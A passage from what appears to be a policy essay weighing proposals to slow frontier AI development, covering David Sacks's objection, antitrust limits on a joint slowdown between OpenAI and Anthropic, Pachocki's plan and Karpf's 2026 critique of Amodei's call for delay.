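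Ending the feud wouldn't be enough to slow AI down. Google, Meta, SpaceX and several Chinese companies would still be competing, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have to trust or check them as well as each other.

David Sacks objects to all these proposals for the simpler reason that the companies are free to slow down without new regulation. The companies can't easily dismiss this, because each slowed down on its own in 2026, and Anthropic's share price rose when it announced its delay. If a six-week delay does so little harm, Anthropic could at least try a longer one before asking Congress to impose a wait on everyone.

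Sacks's objection is weaker when applied to a joint slowdown. American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and a joint promise to delay better models could look like one. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support. Pachocki's plan may partly avoid the problem because each laboratory would adopt the limits independently, though it would then have no assurance that the others would follow.

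In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and concludes that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower one. A slowdown might well protect the leader, as OpenAI has reason to notice. But Amodei's plan would not give Anthropic all the protection it might want. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules in most areas, and he says that complying with the law shouldn't shield AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness.
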